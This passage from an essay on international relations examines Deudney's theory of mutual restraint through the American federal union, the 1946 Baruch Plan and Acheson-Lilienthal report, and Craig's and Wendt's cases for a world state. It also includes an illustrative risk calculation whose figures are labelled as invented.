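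This answers Hobbes in theory, but it leaves open whether there was one American people or thirteen. *A More Perfect Union* (Craninckx, 2023) shows that scholars still disagree about where sovereignty lay in the Philadelphian system. Deudney and Inoguchi place it in the people, while the political scientist Taesuh Cha describes states pooling their sovereignty. *The International Law Origins of American Federalism* (Bellia and Clark, 2020) traces the doctrines that protect American states from federal power to the law of nations, under which a state keeps whatever it has not clearly surrendered. The vagueness helped in 1788, because people who disagreed about sovereignty could vote for the same document, but it did a lot of damage later.

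The union also differed from a league because it governed individuals directly. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, Congress sent its demands to the states, which often ignored them, and its only remedy would have been war against a member. Hamilton called this the great vice of the old system. Under the Constitution, federal courts and tax collectors could act against individuals, so a marshal could arrest a smuggler in Charleston without the federal government having to fight South Carolina.

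### Who held the muskets

The Constitution also divided control of armed force. Only Congress could declare war or raise an army, and it could fund an army for no more than two years at a time. The president commanded the army but could not fund it. The delegates considered having two commanders, like the Roman consuls, and Deudney says they decided against it partly because they remembered Cannae, where Hannibal destroyed a Roman army under two consuls. States could not keep regular troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, but they had their militias, part-time forces in which most white men of fighting age had to serve. State governments chose the officers and trained the men. Congress could call out the militias to enforce federal law, put down insurrections or repel invasions.

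The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007) traces this mixture to two schools of British opinion. Radical Whigs thought that a regular army had no place in a free society. Moderate Whigs wanted a small one because they thought part-time soldiers could not beat professionals alone, and the War of Independence had largely proved the moderates right.

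In Federalist No. 46, Madison calculated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that a tyrant who raised one would face nearly half a million militiamen under officers loyal to their states. The actual army was much smaller, with about 700 men in 1789, about 6,000 in 1832 and about 16,000 in 1860, when France, with a somewhat larger population, had around 400,000. The states reported some 525,000 militiamen in 1803 and more than a million by the late 1820s, but many of them drilled at most once a year, and plenty had no working musket.

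The members also guaranteed one another's safety. The union promised every state a republican form of government, protection from invasion and, if the state asked, help against "domestic violence", meaning riots and revolts.

The system had its first serious test in 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal tax on whiskey. Under a law of 1792, the president could call out the militia against such a revolt only after a federal judge certified that the courts and marshals could not cope. James Wilson, a Supreme Court justice, signed the certificate, and Washington called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The rebellion collapsed without a battle, and most of the troops went home. Congress removed the requirement for a judge's certificate the following year.

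The War of 1812 against Britain was less encouraging. The governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island thought the war foolish and refused to hand over their militias. In 1814 militiamen guarding Washington ran from a smaller British force, which then burned the Capitol. The states could clearly restrain the centre, but the union could get by with such a weak defence only because Britain was far away and busy fighting Napoleon for most of the war.

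In *The State's Monopoly of Force and the Right to Bear Arms*, Leider (2021) argues against the idea that American government should have a monopoly of force, and rejects the view that this scattering of weapons was a stage the country had yet to outgrow. Deudney makes the narrower claim that an order without such a monopoly can work. The American union mostly worked for its members for seven decades.

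### Did the nation come first?

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, thought that constitutional arrangements could not explain the peace among the states. Deudney reports his view that the founding was an event in the history of a single nation, exceptional in size but not in form, and that the Americans were already a community when they wrote their constitution. If so, states that are not a community can learn little from the case.

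Jay's first essay in the *Federalist* supports Morgenthau. Jay thanked Providence for giving the country to "one united people", with the same ancestors, language and religion. He exaggerated, since about a fifth of the population had African ancestors and about a third of Pennsylvanians were German. But his description was roughly true of the men who ran the state governments.

Deudney replies that the culture these men shared was mainly English, so it cannot have made them a separate people. He adds that if ethnic identity had motivated independence, the French Canadians would have rebelled and the English colonists would have stayed loyal. He also cites the historian James McPherson, who observed that Americans generally wrote "the United States are" before the Civil War and "the United States is" after it. This evidence suggests that the nation developed from the union, and fairly late.

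These replies are strong against the claim that a finished nation existed in 1787, but weaker against the more modest claim that a common language, English law and long practice with elected assemblies made mutual restraint much easier to set up. Reilly makes this point, saying that restraining institutions depend on honesty and public spirit in the people who run them, and that the world is "full of failed states with splendid constitutions". Still, a shared culture was clearly not enough to prevent war. Americans went to war with each other in 1861 after sharing a language, a religion and a constitution for more than seventy years.

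### People outside the bargain

About 700,000 people were enslaved in the United States in 1790, and nearly four million in 1860. The Constitution gave their owners several advantages. It counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders extra votes in Congress and in choosing presidents. It required free states to return people who escaped. Its promise to help states against domestic violence covered slave revolts, and in 1831 federal soldiers set out from Fort Monroe to help Virginia put down Nat Turner's revolt. The union was a negarchy for white citizens, but enslaved people lived under a hierarchy backed partly by the armed force of the free states.

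Critics fault republican security theory for celebrating liberty among the members while neglecting slavery and empire, on which much of that liberty depended. Deudney regards slavery as a relic of an older society and foreign to liberal principles. He may be right about its origins, but the number of enslaved people grew more than fivefold under the union. Slavery also fails his own test of security because it was enforced through violence.

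He could fairly answer that the union did not create slavery, and that separate southern states would have kept it too, perhaps for longer, though this second claim can't be tested. But for decades Congress kept the peace among the states by promising not to interfere with slavery where it existed, so the members' security depended partly on leaving people enslaved.

Expansion raises the same difficulty. If the states had been rivals, some might have allied with Native nations against their neighbours, as European powers in America had often done. The union ruled out such alliances and gave the states a common army to call on. In the winter of 1838 to 1839, soldiers and militiamen drove some 16,000 Cherokees out of the south-east, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. Ten years later, the United States took what is now California and most of the south-west from Mexico after a war it had largely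 provoked.

Deudney acknowledges this record. He points out that many Native peoples governed themselves by wide participation, so the wars against them count against the widely held thesis that democracies do not fight one another. He also suggests that the open frontier let Americans get the land they wanted by migration and purchase, without the kind of popular imperialism found in ancient Athens. That distinction probably made little difference to the Cherokees. Mutual restraint protects its participants, but it can make them more dangerous to everyone else because they no longer have to guard against each other.

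### From Missouri to Fort Sumter

Madison had expected a large republic to contain so many factions that no single one could dominate. In 1819, the dispute over Missouri's application to become a slave state showed that the division over slavery could override all others. There were then eleven free states and eleven slave states. The House, where the more populous free states had more seats, voted to restrict slavery in Missouri, but the Senate refused. Under the compromise of 1820, Missouri joined as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and Congress banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′.

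Once the variety of factions no longer served as a safeguard, the two sections relied on a balance of power in the Senate, where every state had two votes. Deudney cites the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who noted how closely these sectional bargains resembled European treaties. Congress kept the numbers of slave and free states level for thirty years, admitting Arkansas and then Michigan, and Florida and Texas before Iowa and Wisconsin. But this balance needed a steady supply of new land. Deudney quotes David Potter's observation that, as a result, northerners who believed in an American nation tried to stop it growing, while southerners who denied that it was a nation wanted to extend it "from pole to pole".

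The next crisis was about taxes on imports, which South Carolina blamed for its economic troubles. In November 1832 a state convention declared two federal tariffs void within its borders and threatened to secede if the federal government used force. The convention drew on the theory of John C. Calhoun, then vice president, that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty, so each state could block a federal law it thought unconstitutional. He later wrote, "It is, indeed, the negative power which makes the constitution". This is one of the purest statements of the central idea in Deudney's theory, which is awkward for the theory because Calhoun was the ablest defender of slavery in American politics.

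South Carolina raised about 25,000 volunteers, four times as many men as the federal army had. President Andrew Jackson called disunion by armed force treason, reinforced the forts at Charleston and moved the customs house into one of them, so that federal officers could tax ships in the harbour without entering the city. In March 1833 Congress authorised him to use force and lowered the tariff at the same time. South Carolina withdrew its nullification of the tariffs and then, to save face, nullified the law authorising force.

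The arrangement for judging disputes between a state and the union failed here because South Carolina did not accept the Supreme Court's claim to be the judge. Other restraints held. The state's volunteers made it harder for the union to coerce the state, as Madison had predicted, and no other state joined South Carolina. Because both sides got something and could claim to have won, they left unsettled whether a state could defy the union.

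California's admission in 1850 ended the balance in the Senate by making it sixteen free states to fifteen slave states. In exchange, the South got a harsher law on escaped slaves. In 1854 Congress repealed the Missouri line and let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska decide whether to allow slavery. Armed men from both North and South poured into Kansas and killed dozens of people. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Dred Scott* case that Congress had never had the power to ban slavery in the territories. The ruling meant Congress could not draw a new line by ordinary law, and it persuaded many northerners that the Court sided with the South. Deudney notes that when Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859, the southern position began to look irrecoverable without new slave territory in the Caribbean.

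Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying a slave state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, and the Supreme Court still favored the South. But slaveholders feared that as more free states joined the Union, their power to block new laws would shrink. South Carolina seceded in December, and six more states followed by February. The seceding states chose to act while they were still strong, which is also how Hobbes's individuals reason.

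The division of armed force now worked against the union. Most of the army's 16,000 men were scattered across the West, and state troops in the South took over federal forts and arsenals. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen. Four more states seceded rather than supply them. The militias, which were meant to deter a tyrant at the centre, gave both sides the beginnings of an army.

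For a long time historians put the number of Civil War dead at about 620,000. In 2024 Joan Barceló and colleagues used complete census records to estimate about 698,000, or roughly one in 45 people in the country.

### Was it bound to end this way?

Hobbes would have expected divided power to end in civil war. The American Civil War led to a stronger central government and a union that no state could leave. One could conclude that negarchy just turns into hierarchy slowly.

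The centralisation is easy to exaggerate. The army had about a million men at the end of the war and fewer than 30,000 ten years later. Southern states soon recovered enough independence to take the vote from most Black citizens and withhold it until the 1960s. Deudney attributes the later growth of presidential power mainly to increasingly intense competition with the rest of the world. On his account, the union became more hierarchical as the ocean protected it less. This explains the twentieth century better than it explains 1861, when war began without a foreign threat.

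A better defence is that the union failed over one particular issue, slavery. It could settle quarrels over tariffs, debts and borders because each side could take part of what it wanted, but slavery was harder to compromise on. The balance also depended on the number of states on each side, which migration kept changing whatever Congress agreed. An arrangement that froze the relative strength of the two sections might have lasted longer, with terrible consequences for enslaved people. So the war doesn't prove that mutual restraint must collapse, but it does show that restraints can fail one after another when a party expects to be permanently outvoted on something it considers essential. States with rival systems of government are likely to expect that from the start.

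### What could other states copy?

Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the system could work internationally. They seem right about the system as a whole, though some of its parts might work better internationally than others.

Popular sovereignty is the hardest feature of the American union to reproduce between countries. Reilly calls it the key to all negarchy and finds it "almost wholly lacking at the transnational level". Without a common people, authority has to come from the governments that sign the agreement, and each will claim the right to judge when the others have broken it. Members of such a union would start from the position South Carolina took in 1832. The guarantee of republican government is also hard to reproduce, because a one-party state will not promise to preserve elections abroad and face the same demand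 at home. Even giving the union direct authority over individuals would require governments to let foreign officials question, and perhaps arrest, their citizens.

People who take the American union as a model have often responded by limiting membership. In 1939 the journalist Clarence Streit proposed a federation of Atlantic democracies. The Streit Council, which continues his work, concedes in *Why Federalism* (2025) that such plans usually assume competitive multiparty democracy, which excludes China, and that federalists have repeatedly put off deciding what to do about this. A union of democracies could keep the peace among its members and still face China as a rival. Critics also suspect that such a union would in practice be an American-led order.

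The rules about weapons require less agreement. States with nothing in common could cap their standing forces, keep part of them out of readiness, or require a second party's consent before using them, as the law of 1792 required a judge's signature. A rival might even be a safer choice for the second party, because it has no reason to do the first a favour. However, Americans in 1800 could learn the size of their army from public accounts and newspapers. A closed government doesn't publish such figures, so the other states would need to send inspectors and decide in advance what to do if they were turned away.

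## The Baruch Plan and the case for a world state

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. Some scholars conclude from this failure that states will never trust partial controls on such weapons, so only a world state can end the danger. Deudney accepts that the danger calls for some kind of world government but denies that this government has to be a state.

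On Deudney's scale, violence interdependence was not yet intense in 1946. The United States had about nine bombs, and its propeller-driven aircraft would have needed hours to deliver them. But in a secret memorandum that January, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff expected that rockets might one day carry atomic weapons, and they knew of no defence that could guarantee protection. They estimated that a determined great power could build the bomb in five to seven years with foreign equipment, or in fifteen to twenty without it. The Soviet Union did so in less than four, partly through espionage.

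### Why inspectors would not be enough

That same month, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, was the chairman. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three business executives. They first looked for a good system of inspection, but after some weeks they decided that inspection alone would fail. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explains why.

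The main trouble is that making fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves much of the same work. If countries may do the first but not the second, an inspector has to judge what the operators intend. The consultants cite an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to search people as well as read meters, and someone would have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few able scientists would want such a dreary job, and less able ones would miss things, since nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Foreigners prying into mines and laboratories would also cause constant friction, and each country's suspicion of the others would tempt it to start a secret project.

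The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries and the plants that make bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power from "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that must be removed before the fuel can be used in bombs.

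Cheating is much easier to spot if only the Authority may mine uranium. Any other uranium mine is then a violation, whatever its owner says it is for, so inspectors don't have to judge the owner's intentions. For places where the Authority had no right of access, the consultants suggested that it could take its evidence to the International Court, which might ask the country concerned to let the inspectors in.

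The plan also addressed the risk that a country would seize the Authority's plants. The Authority would have at most a token guard, which could not stop a national army, so it would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep what the consultants called a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and all would start the arms race on roughly equal terms.

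In Deudney's terms this is a largely negarchical design. The Authority controls the materials that states would need to make bombs, but its plants are on the states' territory, so neither side can easily dominate the other. The design's safety depends on how much warning there would be before a state that seized a plant could build a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that this would take a country up to twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

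### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, as his negotiator. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority and most of its powers. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment to be "immediate, swift, and sure", with no country able to veto it. The United Nations Charter gave each of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, a veto over Council action.

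Baruch was also firmer about timing than the earlier report. He said that America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Acheson's committee had noted in its covering letter that American production would have to stop at some stage but that the report did not say when. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had advised Baruch to go further and accept no treaty limiting American production until inspection had proved effective and peace treaties with the defeated countries were in force.

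The Americans had not settled what would happen after that. Department of State minutes from August 1946 show Baruch's delegation still unsure whether any bombs should exist anywhere. A world without them seemed simpler, but the delegates didn't know how anyone would then deal with a violator.

Removing the veto would probably not have made punishment more certain. Punishing a great power means going to war with it, and a majority vote does not make anyone more willing to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a threat of united action against violators was vital, but they admitted that carrying it out would probably start an atomic war. To the Soviet government, though, the veto was the only formal protection against a majority of countries friendlier to Washington than to Moscow. Like a southern state in the 1850s, the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted on everything that mattered.

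### One side feared cheating, the other feared capture

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and destroyed existing stocks. Countries would discuss how to verify the ban only after it took effect. The two plans put disarmament and verification in opposite orders. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory while America still had bombs under Baruch's plan, whereas America would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building under Gromyko's.

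The quarrel over order reflected different fears. The Americans mainly feared that the Soviets would cheat without the Authority noticing. The Soviets had more reason to fear that the Authority would see everything they did and take orders from Washington. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2018), stresses that only the United States could then have supplied most of the experts and the forces to invade a violator. Stalin would have seen a supranational body with real power over atomic weapons as a form of American empire.

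These fears are hard to address together. Giving an authority more inspectors and more force makes cheating harder, but it also makes the authority more dangerous if captured. Baruch's changes reassured the side that feared cheating and further alarmed the side that feared capture. The consultants' proposal to spread the plants around was one of the few that addressed both fears.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, responded to American criticism that the Soviet proposals contained no controls. Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. But the veto would have stayed in place, and a Soviet diplomat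 had privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

On 31 December 1946, the United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not put the plan into effect, because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The Authority was never created, so although the episode is good evidence of what two rival governments would accept in 1946, it provides almost no evidence of how well shared control works in practice.

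### Is 99 per cent good enough?

Craig draws a more general lesson from the January memorandum, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They thought the only lasting solution was a world state in which nations gave up enough sovereignty to secure the rule of law, though they called this "as yet apparently unattainable".

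The Chiefs wrote about seven weeks before the Acheson-Lilienthal report, so they were not judging its proposals. The systems they found inadequate relied on inspecting atomic industries that stayed in national hands, an approach the consultants also rejected. The Chiefs also recommended continuing every effort to find a workable system, because the alternative was an arms race. But their point applies to the Authority too, since it could have missed a secret mine or plant.

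Building on it, Craig argues that no state will give up its nuclear weapons unless it is certain that all the others have done so and cannot rearm. A few of these weapons can decide a war, and they are easy to hide and quick to rebuild. Only a body stronger than every state can provide that certainty. If a state keeps its nuclear weapons, the body can't coerce it without risking nuclear war. Craig concludes that the body must have a monopoly of the weapons used to wage war, which makes it a state in the sociologist Max Weber's sense.

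In a later essay on disarmament, Craig imagines that several nuclear powers might disarm but that the last two or three would stop, because whichever disarmed first could find itself at the mercy of a rival with a hidden arsenal. Craig asks supporters of disarmament to suppose that the last two nuclear powers are the United States and Nazi Germany, and to say whether they would want the United States to disarm first.

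This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one against restraints that leave countries with some. In a hypothetical case, a country has 1,000 bombs and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them, so ten are hidden. If its rivals have none, ten bombs may be enough to dictate terms. If its rivals each keep 100, in storage and under locks that need a second party's code, the ten hidden bombs are far less useful. Whether 99 per cent is good enough therefore depends on how many bombs the honest countries keep. Deudney's proposals mostly concern arsenals that are smaller, slower to use and under shared control, so they can tolerate some cheating.

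Craig answers that if states keep weapons, they can still fight a nuclear war, so the problem remains unsolved. This is true, since restraint of this kind only lowers the risk, and Craig wants to eliminate that risk permanently.

But a world state cannot promise that either. Its inspectors would face the same small, easily hidden bombs, so a monopoly that depended on finding every one would also be exposed to the Joint Chiefs' one per cent. A province with ten bombs could defy the capital. The world state might keep some nuclear weapons, as Craig allows it could for a time, but then peace between the capital and the rebels would again rest on deterrence.

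Craig's argument about coercion is stronger. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, one of his examples, a world authority without a monopoly of force would have to accept the invasion or go to war. Deudney's restraints would not defeat an invader. At best they would slow the use of nuclear weapons and ensure that a country gained little by breaking the rules first.

### Wendt's road to a world state

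The political scientist Alexander Wendt defines a world state more fully than Craig does. As Craig summarises it, such a state has four features:

1. It has a monopoly of organised force.
2. Its subjects, meaning all the nations of the world, regard that force as legitimate.
3. It is sovereign, so it can make law for all of them and enforce it.
4. It is an actor, able to make decisions and carry them out as a single body.

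An empire that ruled the world by terror would have the first feature without the second. The United Nations arguably has some legitimacy but lacks the other three. Craig's argument concerns only the first feature and other powers' willingness to accept it.

In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), Wendt argues that history is heading towards such a state whether or not anyone intends it. People and groups want recognition, by which he means that others accept their right to exist and to be different. They will fight for it if they have to. Meanwhile, rivalry under anarchy keeps making weapons more destructive, which raises the cost of denying people recognition. Wendt thinks these two pressures push the world through five stages, each unstable for its own reason:

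1. **A system of states.** States do not accept one another's right to exist, so any of them may try to conquer the rest. Better weapons make this ever more costly.
2. **A society of states.** Governments recognise one another's sovereignty, but war remains an accepted tool of policy, and the people who die in it get no recognition at all.
3. **A world society.** States are expected to settle disputes peacefully, and individuals count for something across borders. But nobody has to help the victim if a state attacks anyway.
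4. **Collective security.** States promise to defend one another, but each can withdraw its promise, so protection lasts only as long as the others feel like providing it.
5. **A world state.** Members give up the right to leave, and a common authority can enforce everyone's recognition.

Wendt's world state could be quite loose. In an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Craig reports that it would leave local cultures and politics alone as long as it could stop states from going to war. Wendt even allows states to keep national armies if a common structure can command them against an aggressor. This brings his position closer to Deudney's than the labels suggest, but they still differ over who can restrain that common structure.

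The weakest part of the argument is its claim that a world state is inevitable. An unstable stage could give way to an earlier one instead of the next. Countries tried collective security through the League of Nations after 1919, and when it failed they went back to alliances and conquest. Wendt expects such setbacks but thinks they only delay the outcome, because the pressures that led away from the earlier stages will build up again. That reasoning holds only if the world survives each setback. Craig notes in the 2008 essay that Wendt thinks a war would push the process along, whereas Deudney fears that a nuclear war could end it.

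It is also unclear why a great power should take the last step to a world state, since the United States and China already get plenty of recognition. Wendt replies that smaller groups will acquire increasingly destructive weapons, until even the strongest states can no longer safely ignore them. Perhaps so, but a threatened great power might prefer to crack down on those groups.

### Nowhere to run, and nobody to fight

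Deudney has two main objections to the world state, which Craig sets out fairly before attacking them. The first is the danger of tyranny, which also worried Kant. If a world state turned on its people, they could not flee to another country, as people could in Gibbon's Europe. Nor could a neighbour overthrow the tyrant, as Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, both in 1979.

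Nuclear weapons have already removed part of this protection. No country is likely to invade North Korea to free its people, because its government has the bomb. But tens of thousands of North Koreans have escaped to South Korea, and a world state would leave people no other country to escape to.

Deudney's second objection is that a world state is unnecessary, because a world government would have no foreign enemies. National governments need large armed forces, secrecy and leaders who can act quickly, mainly because of other governments. A world government could do without most of these from the start, so people could deny it the means to oppress them.

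This argument is right about armies. Rulers have often used foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would lose that excuse. But a government can also find enemies at home, and a world government could justify a great deal of surveillance as a search for hidden bombs. The 300 inspectors in a single plant and the lists of scientists' workplaces come from a peaceful proposal by people who disliked the idea. Deudney's order would need less surveillance if it controlled a few scarce materials, as the 1946 Authority was meant to, than if it had to watch everyone who knew some physics.

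The two objections are also in tension. If having no foreign enemies keeps a world government mild, it should make a world state milder too. Craig used Deudney's point this way in 2008 to answer Kant. Deudney can reply that the absence of enemies makes it possible to build a government without an instrument of repression, but that people still have to choose to do so. A world state in Craig's sense would have such an instrument by design, since it would hold all the major weapons.

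### Would it just be American rule?

Craig's main charge is that Deudney's order would in practice be a Pax Americana, a peace that the United States runs. He points to a 2012 paper in which Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry look forward to the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision" and call on America to promote democracy. Craig thinks that only the United States could lead the creation of a liberal world government, and that Russia and China would refuse to join for the same reason Stalin refused Baruch's offer.

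If the illiberal countries refused to join, the liberal countries would have to stay armed against them. They would keep central control of their weapons and a foreign policy to go with them, and the result would look much like the present. Craig sees only two ways for Deudney to get every country to join. The liberal countries could wait for the others to become liberal, which might take forever and fits badly with the claim that the danger is urgent. Or America could build a nuclear advantage large enough to force the others to join, which would risk nuclear war and produce the hierarchy that Deudney opposes.

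The charge applies more to Deudney's foreign policy than to his theory. A plan to spread liberal government will worry governments that aren't liberal. But mutual restraint on weapons does not require the parties to resemble each other, and in later work, as Craig acknowledges, Deudney returned to an arms control regime without the ideological mission. Craig then asks whether America would disarm under a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. It surely would not, but Craig is assuming that somebody has to dominate. Requiring several rivals to consent before anyone can act is meant to prevent such domination.

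Such a rule may not survive differences in power. In 1946 one country had all the atomic bombs and most of the money. In 2018 Craig still called the United States "a liberal hyperpower bestriding the world", which overstates its lead today. China is now strong enough to staff and pay for a large part of any common institution. This makes American control less likely, but rivals of similar strength may also find it harder to agree.

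The same refusal is at least as big a problem for the world state. A Chinese government that will not accept foreign inspectors is very unlikely to hand over its whole arsenal to a world government. Craig recognizes this problem. He says the great powers would reject a world state controlled by any one of them, so they would have to create it by compromise, and before a nuclear war rather than after one. But if they can compromise on who commands every major weapon on earth, they should be able to compromise on a more limited arrangement.

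Craig could reply that the larger step might be easier to accept. People who would never pay a voluntary tax may vote for a compulsory one, because then everyone else has to pay too. Similarly, a state might reject a weak authority that cannot stop cheats but accept a strong one that can. This makes sense if the state fears only cheating, but a state that also fears the authority being captured will like a strong one even less. In 1946, that fear alone gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

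### Getting there from here

Even a good design for preventing war is of little use if the attempt to build it starts one. Inoguchi raises this problem with Deudney, asking who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. He wonders whether the United States might play the part of Elizabeth I of England, who, in his account, established absolute rule by weakening the medieval powers around her. It would be odd for a system of mutual restraint to begin with one power weakening the others.

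This problem is harder for a world state. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, once argued that the way to get a world government was to threaten or fight the Soviet Union. Hans Morgenthau had warned in 1947 that a world state might be a "totalitarian monster", but by about 1960 he had decided that nuclear weapons made one necessary. He could not see how to create it. According to Craig, Morgenthau thought that the Cold War had to end first, because neither superpower would accept an authority stronger than itself, and that the only quicker routes were surrender and conquest. Kenneth Waltz feared that trying to set up a world government would cause a global civil war.

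The Joint Chiefs considered some compromises in 1946. The United States could hold the bomb as trustee for everyone, but they thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse. Or the Security Council could own a common stock of bombs. But the Council has no territory, so the bombs would have to be kept in some member's country, and dividing them among several countries would give each a weapon ready for a surprise attack.

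Deudney's approach has one advantage here: states can adopt it in small steps. Two rivals can each store some warheads away from their missiles this year and see what happens before doing more. If one backs out, the other has not lost much. A world state can also grow gradually, but at some point command over the decisive weapons has to pass to the centre, and after that a member that regrets its choice may be unable to leave. The European Union shows how far gradual steps can go among friendly countries and where they tend to stop, since its members still control their own armed forces. The arms treaties that Washington and Moscow signed from 1972 onwards are a better test of whether enemies can take such steps.

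### Fifty years with invented numbers

Suppose that someone could build either order. The choice would then depend partly on how likely each is to end in disaster, and a simple calculation shows what one would need to know. **All the probabilities here are invented.**

If each of nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the probability of no nuclear war over 50 years is 0.999^(9 × 50), or about 0.64. The probability of at least one is therefore about 36 per cent. If mutual restraints halve each state's yearly chance to 0.05 per cent, the 50-year probability of at least one nuclear war falls to about 20 per cent.

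Suppose that a world state removes this danger completely but has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of turning into a lasting despotism. Over 50 years, the chance of despotism is about 22 per cent, slightly worse than the risk under the restraints. If the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the 50-year figure is about 5 per cent, and the world state looks much better.

| Invented case | Disaster | Total chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
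|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states, no new restraints | Nuclear war | 0.9% | 36% |
| Nine states, restraints halve the risk | Nuclear war | 0.45% | 20% |
| World state, higher risk of tyranny | Lasting despotism | 0.5% | 22% |
| World state, lower risk of tyranny | Lasting despotism | 0.1% | 5% |

With these numbers, the world state is the safer choice only if its yearly chance of becoming a despotism is below about 0.45 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance, and small disagreements about it are enough to change which choice is safer.

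The table also leaves out the risk of the transition itself. If the attempt to create a world state has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the 5 per cent in the last row becomes about 14 per cent, and the 22 per cent above it becomes about 30. Setting up restraints carries some risk too, though probably less if states can do it in steps. The comparison also treats a nuclear war and a lasting despotism as equally bad. Someone who thinks one is ten times worse than the other should weight the rows accordingly.

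The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that what one state does in one year doesn't affect the chances for any other state or year. This is plainly false, since a crisis over Taiwan would raise the risk for China and the United States at once. If the dangerous years are the same for every state, the risks overlap and the total is lower. In the extreme case that all nine states would start a war only in the same years, the first figure falls from 36 per cent to about 5.

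Uncertainty about the inputs also affects the estimate. Suppose that each state's yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent, and that the same value applies to all nine. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the 50-year risk is about 30 per cent rather than 36, because in half of the cases the risk is zero.

History does little to narrow down the true values. The world went 81 years without a nuclear war, from 1946 to 2026. That rules out a very high yearly risk, but a total risk of 3.6 per cent every year would still have left about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 81. The record is also consistent with a risk close to zero. There is no record for a world state, and national dictatorships are a poor guide because many of them fell to foreign armies, exiles or competition with freer countries, none of which a world state would face.

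## Nuclear arms control from SALT to the end of New START

By the late 1960s, violence interdependence between the United States and the Soviet Union was intense, since each could destroy the other no matter which fired first. From 1972 the two governments signed a series of treaties limiting their nuclear forces, and they later let each other's officers inspect their missile bases. This is the closest that rival great powers have come to mutual restraint. Morgenthau's explanation of the American union, that its members were already one community, cannot explain this restraint, because the two countries had little in common. The last of the treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

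### Repair, reform and revolution

How much people expect of such treaties depends on how much they think nuclear weapons changed. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Deudney sorts views of that change into three schools.

The repair school holds that nuclear weapons changed little. The bomb is one more military invention, and states should handle it as they handled earlier ones, with good strategy and better weapons, including missile defences. The reform school holds that deterrence plus arms control is enough. If each side can always retaliate, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, and agreements can make that balance steadier. States stay in charge and anarchy continues. The revolution school holds that security needs a changed world order. Deudney and Craig both belong to this school, but they disagree about whether the new order should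 be a state.

Deudney thinks the repair school has had the most influence on what nuclear states do. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) suggests that it still has that influence. The treaties were the reform school's main achievement.

### Waltz's peace and the false alarms

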